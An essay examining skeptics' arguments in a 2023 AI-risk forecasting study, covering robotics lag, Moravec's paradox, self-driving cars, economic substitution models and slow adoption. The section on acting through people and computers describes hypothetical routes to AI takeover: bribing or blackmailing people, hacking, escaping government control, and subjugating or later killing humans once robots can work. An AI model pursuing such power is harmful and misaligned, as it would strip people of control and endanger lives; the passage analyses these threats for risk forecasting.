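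The size of that limit depends on how long robots take to reach human physical skill after powerful AI arrives. If that lag is fixed, a forecaster who gives powerful AI the same chance of arriving each year, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, would put the chance of having both by then at about 87% for a 10-year lag and 67% for a 40-year lag.

Even the longer lag can't explain why the skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe were so low. The concerned group's figures imply about a 23% risk of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. Someone could accept that 23% but think the danger begins only once AI also has physical skill. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, they would have to put the chance of AI gaining that skill by 2100 at about 0.5%. Few people would be that pessimistic about robots over 77 years, so the skeptics must have been relying mainly on other arguments.

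### Moravec's paradox

The first step of the argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, have been harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote, in a sentence quoted in Rickard's *Moravec's Paradox*, that computers could fairly easily show "adult-level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. The psychologist Steven Pinker later shortened this to the lesson that hard problems are easy and easy problems are hard, according to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a 2023 *Atlantic* article.

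Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the parts of the brain for these skills are highly developed. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox* quotes him calling reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He believed that reasoning works only because older, mostly unconscious skills support it. People underestimate how hard it is to pick up a cup because they never notice the calculations involved.

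But how long ago a skill evolved doesn't reliably predict how hard it will be to automate. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining each cat in a photograph, which software couldn't do as well as people until the 2010s. The second skill took about 60 years longer, but machines still caught up on this part of vision, even though vision evolved very long ago.

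Another explanation is a shortage of training data. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard fingers press on a jar lid or how a wrist adjusts when the lid slips. Robot makers have to produce this data by guiding machines through tasks, running simulations or filming people. The shortage could ease once robots are useful enough to sell, since 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would gather about 5.8 million hours of experience a year. Until then, companies have to pay for most of the data themselves.

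Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, doubts that robots can learn dexterity just from videos of people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. The hand alone has about 17,000 touch receptors. Learning from large amounts of data worked for speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and light, but Brooks sees no comparable tradition of capturing touch. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that humanoid robots will soon do skilled manual work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will by 2100, because engineers have more than 70 years to build better sensors.

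The *Atlantic* article attributes some of robotics' slower progress to its having fewer resources than AI research. If that is the main cause, investment could shorten the lag fairly quickly.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, challenges the paradox itself. To test it properly, someone would have to rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then compare the ratings. But the article points out that AI researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking only of problems they find interesting.

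That kind of selection can create the pattern by itself. Suppose equal numbers of tasks are easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. But researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. If they ignore those tasks, every remaining one is easy for one and hard for the other, which looks like a perfect inverse relationship.

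Erdil claims more modestly that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for AI. The criticism doesn't refute this, and it is enough to show that success in law or mathematics doesn't guarantee success in plumbing, though not that plumbing will take many decades longer. According to You On AI Field Guide, Moravec himself expected machines to master perception and movement once computers became powerful enough.

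### What robots can do

The number of robots in use is a poor measure of their abilities. Most industrial robots follow a script or a remote operator's commands, so Epoch AI excluded them from its 2026 assessment of autonomous robots. It considered only machines that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. For each task, Epoch looked at whichever robot performed best, whether a humanoid, an arm or a wheeled platform.

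Robots' stunts can be misleading too. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that speakers at a conference that December warned against being too impressed by acrobatic robots, because many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, said robots handle complex tasks well in controlled environments. A backflip on a flat floor is much the same every time, whereas staircases differ in height, depth, lighting and clutter.

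Ordinary housework is a better test of general physical skill. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, highlights Benjie Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics", whose events include using a key, scrubbing grease off a pan, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut-butter sandwich. These tasks require little abstract thought, but robotics experts consider them exceptionally hard for autonomous machines.

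Robots' success rates depend heavily on the setting and on who chooses the tasks. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso after learning from its own practice. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robots' rate of work and roughly halved their failures. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had chosen and trained for.

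Results were much worse in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 long household tasks in simulated homes. The winning system scored 26%, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). The score includes partial credit, so the system may have fully completed a smaller share of the tasks. Simulated objects also behave differently from real ones, and robots have had a year to improve since. Still, the gap between making espresso well and scoring 26% across varied chores suggests robots were much further from general competence than from competence at selected jobs.

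Robots benefit directly from progress in other kinds of AI. Epoch expects general language and vision models to handle more of the reasoning in robot tasks, such as working out what someone wants, deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a long plan. The robotics company Figure already uses OpenAI's models for this. Powerful AI would therefore solve part of the robotics problem on arrival, and might help engineers with the rest. It would still have to learn physical skills, such as sensing by touch when a wet glass starts to slip.

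### Acting through people and computers

The concerned group disputed the second step of the argument, that AI needs physical skill to gain power. Quentin pointed out that people could carry out an AI's plans, willingly or because of bribery or blackmail, and that many important actions require only a computer. A government might also misuse an AI system and then lose control of it. Vincent thought that an AI that was good enough at hacking could be extremely dangerous even if it was still worse than people at moving around.

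The first part of this reply seems right. A shipping magnate controls a fleet without being able to repair an engine, because the law, money and other people's cooperation turn the magnate's instructions into physical work. An AI that could earn money and negotiate contracts might gain control of resources in a similar way.

But power that depends on cooperation is easier to take away. Workers can refuse instructions, banks can freeze accounts, and technicians can disconnect computers. An AI without physical skill might gain a great deal of influence, but to keep running it would need people to maintain power lines and make replacement chips.

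This makes the physical objection stronger against extinction than against a loss of human control. Flint thought AI was more likely to subjugate people than to exterminate them, since an AI seeking resources could treat people as a resource. An AI that still depended on people for physical work would have an even stronger reason to keep them alive. But it might kill them by mistake, or wait to kill them until robots could do the work.

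### How much AI could do without a body

Remote work gives a rough idea of how much of the economy AI could take over without robots. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used surveys of working conditions to exclude jobs that require, for example, daily work outdoors.

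The 37% figure understates what an AI without a body could do, because many other jobs include some planning or paperwork. But these figures are far below 95%, so an AI that could do only remote jobs would not count as powerful AI under the study's definition.

How much extra output would come from automating only remote work depends on how well additional desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the economy needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily. A standard formula for output, relative to its starting level, is

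Output = [0.46 × R^ρ + 0.54 × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

R and P are the amounts of remote and physical work, both starting at 1, and 0.46 is remote jobs' share of wages. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R^0.46 × P^0.54. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100. In the last column, everyone who had a remote job moves into physical work and does it as well as the existing workers, which raises P by 59%.

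| Elasticity (σ) | Output if physical work stays the same | Output if remote workers switch to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.8 | 4.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 1 | 8.3 times | 10.7 times |

The calculation leaves out the time and equipment that such a change would require, and it treats the whole economy as two kinds of work. But it shows why people can agree about AI's cognitive abilities and still disagree about its effects. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in desk work raises output only 1.8-fold unless former desk workers take physical jobs. Spread over ten years, that is about 6% growth a year, short of the 15% in one year that counted as transformative in the 2023 study. With an elasticity of 0.8, growth over the decade would be about 16% a year.

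The last column also suggests why AI might not need robots immediately. Automating office work could free millions of people for physical jobs, and AI could train and direct them.

### From human hands to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, develop this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages. AI first directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, including in the factories that make robots. In the final, more speculative stage, extremely small machines do the manufacturing.

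The second stage matters most for the skeptics' argument. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with existing physical technology and fully automated mental work, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. At that rate, one million capable robots would become a billion in about ten years. If doubling took three years, the same growth would take about 30 years, so someone who expects powerful AI by 2060 could still expect a billion robots before 2100.

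These estimates assume that robots can do almost all the work of making robots, including mining, construction and repairs. If people still have to do a small but essential part, the number of people available to do it limits growth. Brooks's argument about touch therefore matters for this forecast too, because a robot that can't handle a tangled cable can't fully replace the people who wire robots. Cheap artificial researchers might solve that problem, but they would have to test their ideas on physical machines, which can't run much faster than real time.

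Participants in the 2023 study recognized that it matters how much physical power AI controls. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether Flint would be more worried if AI could cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said yes. Pascal thought AI was unlikely to have this ability if it raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years without inventing radically new technology, but fairly likely to have it if growth was 30% a year for longer than that. Over 30 years, those rates would multiply output by about 66 and 2,600, respectively. Rapid growth in robot production could therefore matter to both groups, though they disagreed about whether to expect it.

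### The model-car question

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the physical argument fairly directly in one of the study's short forecasting questions, using wording from Metaculus. They asked whether, by January 1, 2030, an AI system would have the general robotic capabilities needed to assemble a detailed 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. The AI would have to work autonomously from instructions written for people, but it could use any suitable robotic equipment. One successful demonstration would be enough.

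| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that it happens by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 25% | 0.20% |
| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 20% | 0.12% |
| Number of participants who answered | 5 | 11 |

The study also includes a 75% forecast, but only Flint gave it. Flint's forecast of catastrophe would have stayed at 1.1% whether or not a robot assembled the car.

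An appendix table lists how many participants would change their forecasts, but its labels seem to be in the wrong order. In the row labeled as a war between major powers, all seven concerned participants become less worried about AI, whereas elsewhere in the study such a war raises their median forecast of catastrophe to 40%. The row labeled robotics shows nine of 11 skeptics making no change and two becoming more concerned, but these counts may not be about robotics.

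The results make sense if the rows are in alphabetical order, ignoring capital letters, and some of the labels are out of order. The nine-to-two split would then belong to the question about AI writing bug-free code. For robotics, six skeptics would make no change, while the other five and all five members of the concerned group would become more concerned. This matches the main text, where Rosenberg and colleagues write that the concerned group would unanimously worry more after the robotics demonstration. In the row labeled robotics, only four of the five members of that group become more concerned.

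Most skeptics would not change their forecasts on either version, which is odd if they thought weak physical abilities were an important obstacle. This may be partly because the test is undemanding. If assembling the car takes 200 steps, a robot completes each one correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the model, the robot will succeed in only about 13% of attempts. Given ten attempts, it has about a 76% chance of producing at least one good car. That would count as a Yes, even though the same success rate would be unacceptable in a mechanic. The question also sets no limits on time or cost, and working at a tidy workbench is much easier than working in a flooded basement.

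A weak test can still be informative if passing it is unlikely enough. Suppose a skeptic gives a 30% chance that robots will match human physical skill by 2100. The skeptic gives a robot a 10% chance of passing the car test by 2030 if robots will reach that level by 2100, and a 3% chance if they won't. That makes about 5% overall, which was the skeptics' median. If a robot does pass by 2030, the 30% should rise to about 59%. If catastrophe requires that level of physical skill, a 0.12% forecast of catastrophe should roughly double to 0.24%.

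A skeptic who makes no change may therefore think that one demonstration reveals almost nothing about general physical skill, or that physical skill isn't what keeps the risk low. The skeptic may also have already expected capable robots well before 2100, so a success by 2030 would remove little doubt. That could apply to Flint, who thought the demonstration would probably happen.

Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason, although participants spent only about ten minutes on the question. They spent the same time on whether AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software that was better at writing AI software. Nine of the ten skeptics who answered that question would have become more concerned if it did. Many of them apparently cared more about AI acting on its own than about its physical abilities.

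The concerned group's answers are puzzling in the opposite way, since its members had argued that AI could be dangerous without robots. They may have taken a successful demonstration as a sign that AI was progressing faster in general. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered such questions by considering everything they would learn about the world from an event, not just its direct effects.

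A question closer to the skeptics' argument would be whether robots can keep other machines working, for example whether a group of robots will run a small factory for a year, including repairs to themselves and the building, without human help. That would address Ash's point about how hard machines are to keep running and test whether robot factories could grow without human labor, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

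## The objection from a long tail of human tasks

The skeptics' other reservation, as Rosenberg and colleagues summarize it, was that even an AI that can do more than 95% of human cognitive tasks may leave a "long tail" of highly important ones that need people, much as has happened with self-driving cars. The summary doesn't list these tasks or specify what kind of tail the skeptics expected.

The tail could consist of whole kinds of work. AI might beat people at accounting, diagnosis and programming but not at mediating between hostile governments or judging which scientific question deserves a decade of effort. Such an AI could still meet the definition of powerful AI, which allows it to lag behind people in almost 5% of domains.

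Alternatively, the long tail could consist of unusual cases in every domain. AI might handle ordinary tax returns perfectly but fail on one that involves a foreign trust, a recent death and a missing receipt. If such cases made AI worse than people in most lines of work, it would not have reached the 95% threshold, even if it handled ordinary cases well.

### Whole tasks or rare cases

A few hard cases can outweigh many easy ones. In a hypothetical example, AI and a clerk assess the same 1,000 insurance claims. AI does better on 980 routine claims, saving $20 on each, or $19,600 in total. On each of the other 20, its mistakes cost $2,000 more than the clerk's, or $40,000 in total. AI therefore costs $20,400 more overall, despite doing better on 98% of the claims. If its mistakes cost only $500 more per claim, AI would save $9,600 overall.

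People mishandle unusual cases too. AI can outperform people in a domain while failing some cases that a person would get right, as long as its gains on other cases outweigh those failures.

The skeptics describe AI doing 95% of tasks and people doing the rest, which suggests that the long tail consists of whole tasks. But their example is a driverless car, which does the same job as a human driver and gets into trouble when something odd happens, so the tail could instead consist of rare cases within a task. A skeptic who expected some whole tasks to stay with people could give a 90% forecast without contradiction, but one who expected rare cases to keep AI behind people in most domains until 2100 could not. Those who gave 90% or more presumably either had whole tasks in mind or expected AI to handle the rare cases by then.

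### What self-driving cars show

Early forecasts for self-driving cars were much too optimistic. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, first opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

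Cars already drove well on ordinary roads when Brin and Musk made these forecasts, but that is little guide to how much work remains. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. It will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Engineers can't prepare for each kind separately, because they will never have seen most of them, so the car has to cope with situations that nobody planned for.

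Such a situation arose in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, which makes sense after most minor collisions, but this dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

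Companies handle many rare cases by having the car ask a person for help. At Waymo, remote staff answer questions, such as which lane is open, while the car keeps control of the driving. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. If the requests came evenly, one helper could serve 25 to 50 cars. Vogt saw little to gain from reducing the figure much further. People can therefore keep handling some rare cases because paying them is cheap, so their continued involvement is weak evidence that AI could never learn to do the work.

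But requests don't arrive at a steady rate. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. The staff fell behind, and stalled cars added to the congestion.

By spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. A study by its own staff of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That distance is too short to compare deaths, because about one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive. Rare cases kept turning up, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

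The skeptics are right that impressive demonstrations can precede a useful service by many years. But the long tail did not prevent self-driving cars from entering service. Where Waymo operates, its cars seem to crash less often than human drivers, though they still occasionally need human help. AI can therefore outperform people in a domain before it can work without them. Under the definition, economists would decide whether to credit that performance to AI alone or to AI and its human helpers together.

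Self-driving cars are also only one case. Waymo chose which cities to operate in, and driving has a simpler goal than most professional work. But if delays in other domains are about ten years, a 90% forecast for 2100 falls by only about three points, as it does for a ten-year lag in robotics.

### The work behind each further nine

Engineers describe reliability in "nines", so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving AI at Tesla for five years, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about the same work, so a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has completed only the first of several equal stages. He thought his team had gained two or three nines during his time at Tesla.

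If each additional nine of reliability takes two years, going from 90% to 99.999% would take eight years. This helps explain why people who watch a good demonstration expect too much too soon. But that rate also means eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining errors every two years, which is fast progress by most standards. Karpathy's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that powerful AI will arrive by 2100, even though it is a good reason to expect it later than demonstrations suggest.

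How reliable AI needs to be depends on how reliable people are at the same work. An advertising writer whose ideas fail half the time may still be among the best in the business, but an anesthetist can't fail that often. The best AI agent completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects in 2025, far short of 90% reliability, so failures on that work were too common to count as a long tail.

High reliability is also slow to prove. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N successes in a row. For 99.999% reliability, that means roughly 300,000. An AI could attempt 300,000 tax returns in a short time, but testers can't give it 300,000 corporate mergers and wait for the results. In fields where outcomes are rare or slow, AI might exceed human performance long before anyone could show that it had.

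### The most that 95 percent can deliver

Even if AI meets the definition, the work left to people could limit its effect on the economy. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, with the steps done one after another, and five of those hours will always need a person. If AI does the other 95 hours of work instantly, the project takes five hours, a 20-fold speed-up. If AI is only ten times faster than people, its part takes 9.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5, a 6.9-fold speed-up. Any further increase in AI's speed would then make the project less than three times faster.

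In this example, the person can start another project after the five hours. The limit may be tighter if the total amount of human work on the leftover tasks can't grow. How tight it is again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

If human tasks have a weight of 5% and the amount of human work stays at its starting level of 1, the formula for remote and physical work becomes

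Output = [0.95 × A^ρ + 0.05]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

A is the amount of work done on AI's tasks, and it also starts at 1. When σ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as A grows without limit, and output approaches 20^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level.

| Elasticity (σ) | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 1,000 times as much | AI does unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
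| 0.3 | 3.5 times | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 8.5 times | 328 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | 8.9 times | 708 times | No cap |

Elasticities above 1 put no cap on the gain either. At 0.5 the formula reduces to the same fraction as the project calculation, so it gives the same figures. The table also shows that elasticities of 0.5 and 1 imply fairly similar gains if AI multiplies its part of the work by ten, but enormously different gains once AI becomes thousands of times more productive.

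The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Most of the estimates they cite for machines and labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computing became cheaper.

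With an elasticity of 0.3, applying unlimited AI to 95% of the work raises output only 3.6-fold. If the economy took 20 years to reach that level, growth would average about 6.6% a year. That would be extraordinarily fast for a rich country, but less than half the study's threshold for transformative growth.

These caps are less certain than they look because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the 5% of domains left to humans account for 5% of total costs, when their share might be much larger or smaller. If it were 10%, the cap at an elasticity of 0.5 would fall from 20 to 10. The second is that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. If 95% of workers lost their old tasks and could all do the remaining ones equally well, human work on those tasks would rise 20-fold, and so would every cap in the last column. At an elasticity of 0.3, the cap would be about 72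 instead of 3.6. Some displaced workers would move, but they couldn't all retrain as mediators or kindergarten teachers.

A single elasticity is a simplification too. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models AI's economic effects, acknowledges that human and AI work probably combine in more varied ways, and that these will change over time. Businesses can often redesign a process to avoid a scarce step, as shops did when they let customers pick goods from the shelves themselves.

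### Whether the tail has an end

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. The two economists divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each one. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

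The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it and the tail disappears. Korinek and Suh consider this possibility because the human brain has finite computing capacity. If complexity has no maximum, some tasks always stay beyond machines' reach, but their share of the total keeps shrinking.

The model also applies if society chooses to reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. AI could still meet the definition of powerful AI in that case, because the definition concerns how well AI performs, not who gets the job.

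Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity has no maximum and the share left to people shrinks by 1% a year. At that rate, the share takes about 206 years to fall to 5% and another 161 to fall to 1%. In a scenario where machines can do everything after 20 years, it falls to 5% after about 17 years and to zero less than three years later. Someone who gives a 90% chance that machines will be able to do more than 95% of tasks this century can hardly think business as usual is the most likely path.

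Another of their scenarios is closer to what the skeptics described. AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves an endless tail of tasks still to be automated. Wages collapse at first, even though people are still essential for some of the work, then begin rising again around the ninth year.

A simple case shows why wages collapse. Suppose 5% of tasks need people, all tasks matter equally, and the economy has ten machines per worker, each able to do as much of an automated task as a person. The economy then has the capacity of 11 workers for each actual worker. The human tasks need 5% of this, or 0.55 of a worker. The remaining 45% of human labor competes with machines, and because any worker in the model can do any task, this pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns.

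People become scarce again only when there are more than 19 machines per worker, because one worker and 19 machines make 20 units of labor, and 5% of 20 is one worker. Wages in the simulation therefore recover after investors have built enough machines, so a tail of human tasks doesn't guarantee good wages in the meantime. If production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, Korinek and Suh find that wages eventually fall to the machine's level even if some tasks always require people.

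### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They say people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Some weak links are physical, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that a few physical tasks are bottlenecks.

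Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so human work is already a kind of tail. Yet the 19% of tasks left to people accounted for 58% of income in 2023, because cheap machine work made the scarce human work more valuable. The task shares are rough because Jones and Tonetti got them by questioning ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

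They then simulate the future in a March 2026 draft, and warn that its numbers may change. If AI continues past patterns of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. They try three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, a few tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for about 75 years. In this simulation, how fast the tail shrinks matters far more this century than whether some of it is permanent.

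The results are very different if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and whether the long tail exists makes a large difference within a few decades. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which presumably means that the model has left something out.

Economists often find the slower result more plausible. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) argues that there are strong reasons to expect AI to have only a modest effect on total growth for at least a decade or two, even if the technology progresses very rapidly. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes weak links.

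The same problem occurs inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend the saved time on the rest.

Suppose a report needs analysis and writing, and the quality of each equals the share of the day a worker spends on it. The report's value is the two qualities multiplied together. A worker who splits the day evenly produces a report worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI takes over the writing at a quality of only 0.4, below the worker's 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on analysis, and the report's value rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. Automating a task can therefore be worthwhile even when AI does it worse than the person it replaces, and in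 this example it also makes the worker's day of work more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the share of tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces, because displacement depends on which tasks are bottlenecks. A 95% threshold has a similar weakness as a guide to AI's effects. It counts the domains where AI is ahead but doesn't measure how much everything else depends on the remaining domains.

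*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because production needs nearly every link to hold while an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A skeptic can use the long tail to argue for slow growth, or for continued human control of essential work, but needs other reasons to consider AI safe.

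### How quickly the tail could shrink

As AI makes most work cheap, the remaining human work becomes the most valuable thing to automate. In the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5, the share of income going to human tasks rises from 5% to about 34% once AI does ten times as much work on its own tasks. A company that learned to automate the human tasks would then be competing for about a third of all income instead of a twentieth.

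*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes a related argument about data, which some skeptics expected to run short. In its model, machines get better at a task by gathering data as they do it. When tasks can't easily replace one another, investment flows toward those with little data, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are easy to substitute, investors may keep improving machines at what they already do well, and automation may stop at a small set of tasks. A low elasticity of substitution therefore limits the gains from automation while some tasks still need humans, but it also strengthens the incentive to automate those tasks.

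AI could also help with the work. Jones and Tonetti include this in their simulations as a "flywheel", in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In a personal blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that they still expect automation later than they should, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. The 13% figure apparently comes from a later version of their work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

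Karpathy's rule allows for this too, because it is about how much work each nine takes, not how many years. A team that needs two years for each nine would take eight years to add four more, but about 2.7 years if AI doubled the team's effective size every year.

The historical trend is slower, but it also points toward a small tail by 2100. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. At that rate, it would reach 5% around 2100, and at twice that rate, around 2062. These figures include physical work and count a task as automated when a machine does it more cheaply, so they aren't a forecast of powerful AI.

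The reply is weakest for tasks where people must wait years to learn what works. AI can generate ideas in seconds for handling a banking crisis, but real crises may come decades apart, and a simulation contains only the surprises that its designers or the AI thought to include. Ways to raise a child well or maintain a peace agreement for 20 years are hard to test for the same reasons. Adding artificial researchers can't make these results arrive sooner, so such work could remain in the tail after AI has automated most of what people now do at a desk.

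## From existing to being deployed and in control

The 90% and 88% forecasts cover only whether powerful AI will exist by 2100. People would have to use it widely before it could transform the economy, and it could do that without taking control from people. In the 2023 study, the skeptical and concerned groups disagreed about all of these later steps.

### Powerful AI that few people use

The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed. The median concerned participant gave 4%. Dividing these figures by each group's arrival forecast gives a chance of roughly 23% for the skeptics and 4.5% for the concerned group that powerful AI, if it arrives by 2100, won't be in wide use by then.

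The skeptics also disagreed among themselves. The concerned group's 4% lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the skeptics' answers, so at least roughly a quarter of the skeptics must have given 4% or less.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that powerful AI might not be used because of coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs, or other reasons. They didn't ask how likely each reason was. They also didn't define "widely deployed", so it's unclear whether an AI that three governments and a dozen laboratories used every day would count.

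Cost is probably the weakest of the reasons why powerful AI might see only limited use in 2100. It could have that effect only if powerful AI arrived very late in the century or its price stopped falling.

A collective decision could last longer, but most countries able to run the technology would have to keep to it. Vincent, from the concerned group, thought that incentives would push developers to let AI act with less human supervision, and that models would spread quickly to less responsible developers. Riley, also from that group, thought a company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth. Kim, a skeptic, expected governments to pay more attention as AI became more powerful. But another skeptic came to think during the project that people might find AI too useful to give up, even where it could cause harm.

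The skeptics talked most about slow adoption. Blake thought forecasters often underestimate people's attachment to old technology and how long older generations resist change. Ash pointed out that people have to adopt the AI and then adopt whatever it invents, so the delay applies twice. Their argument about adoption persuaded at least one opponent, Quentin, who in the final survey called the delay from integrating AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

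Slow adoption could explain the skeptics' 20.4% without any ban, if they also expected powerful AI fairly late. If adoption takes 20 years, powerful AI that arrives after 2080 won't be in wide use by 2100. The table applies two possible delays to the three invented forecasters from earlier, who all give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 but have different median arrival dates.

| Median arrival date | Chance of arrival without wide use by 2100, if adoption takes 10 years | The same, if adoption takes 20 years |
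|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 2046 | 3.5% | 8% |
| 2070 | 7% | 19% |

With a 20-year delay, the forecaster who expects powerful AI around 2070 comes close to the median skeptic's answer, while the one who expects it around 2033 gives less than the concerned group's 4%. Different arrival dates could therefore explain much of the disagreement about deployment.

### How long adoption would take

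Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They divide the spread of a technology into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention.

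They don't expect AI's effects to be small. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, notes that they also consider electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. But Narayanan says in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, that AI's transformative effects will take decades.

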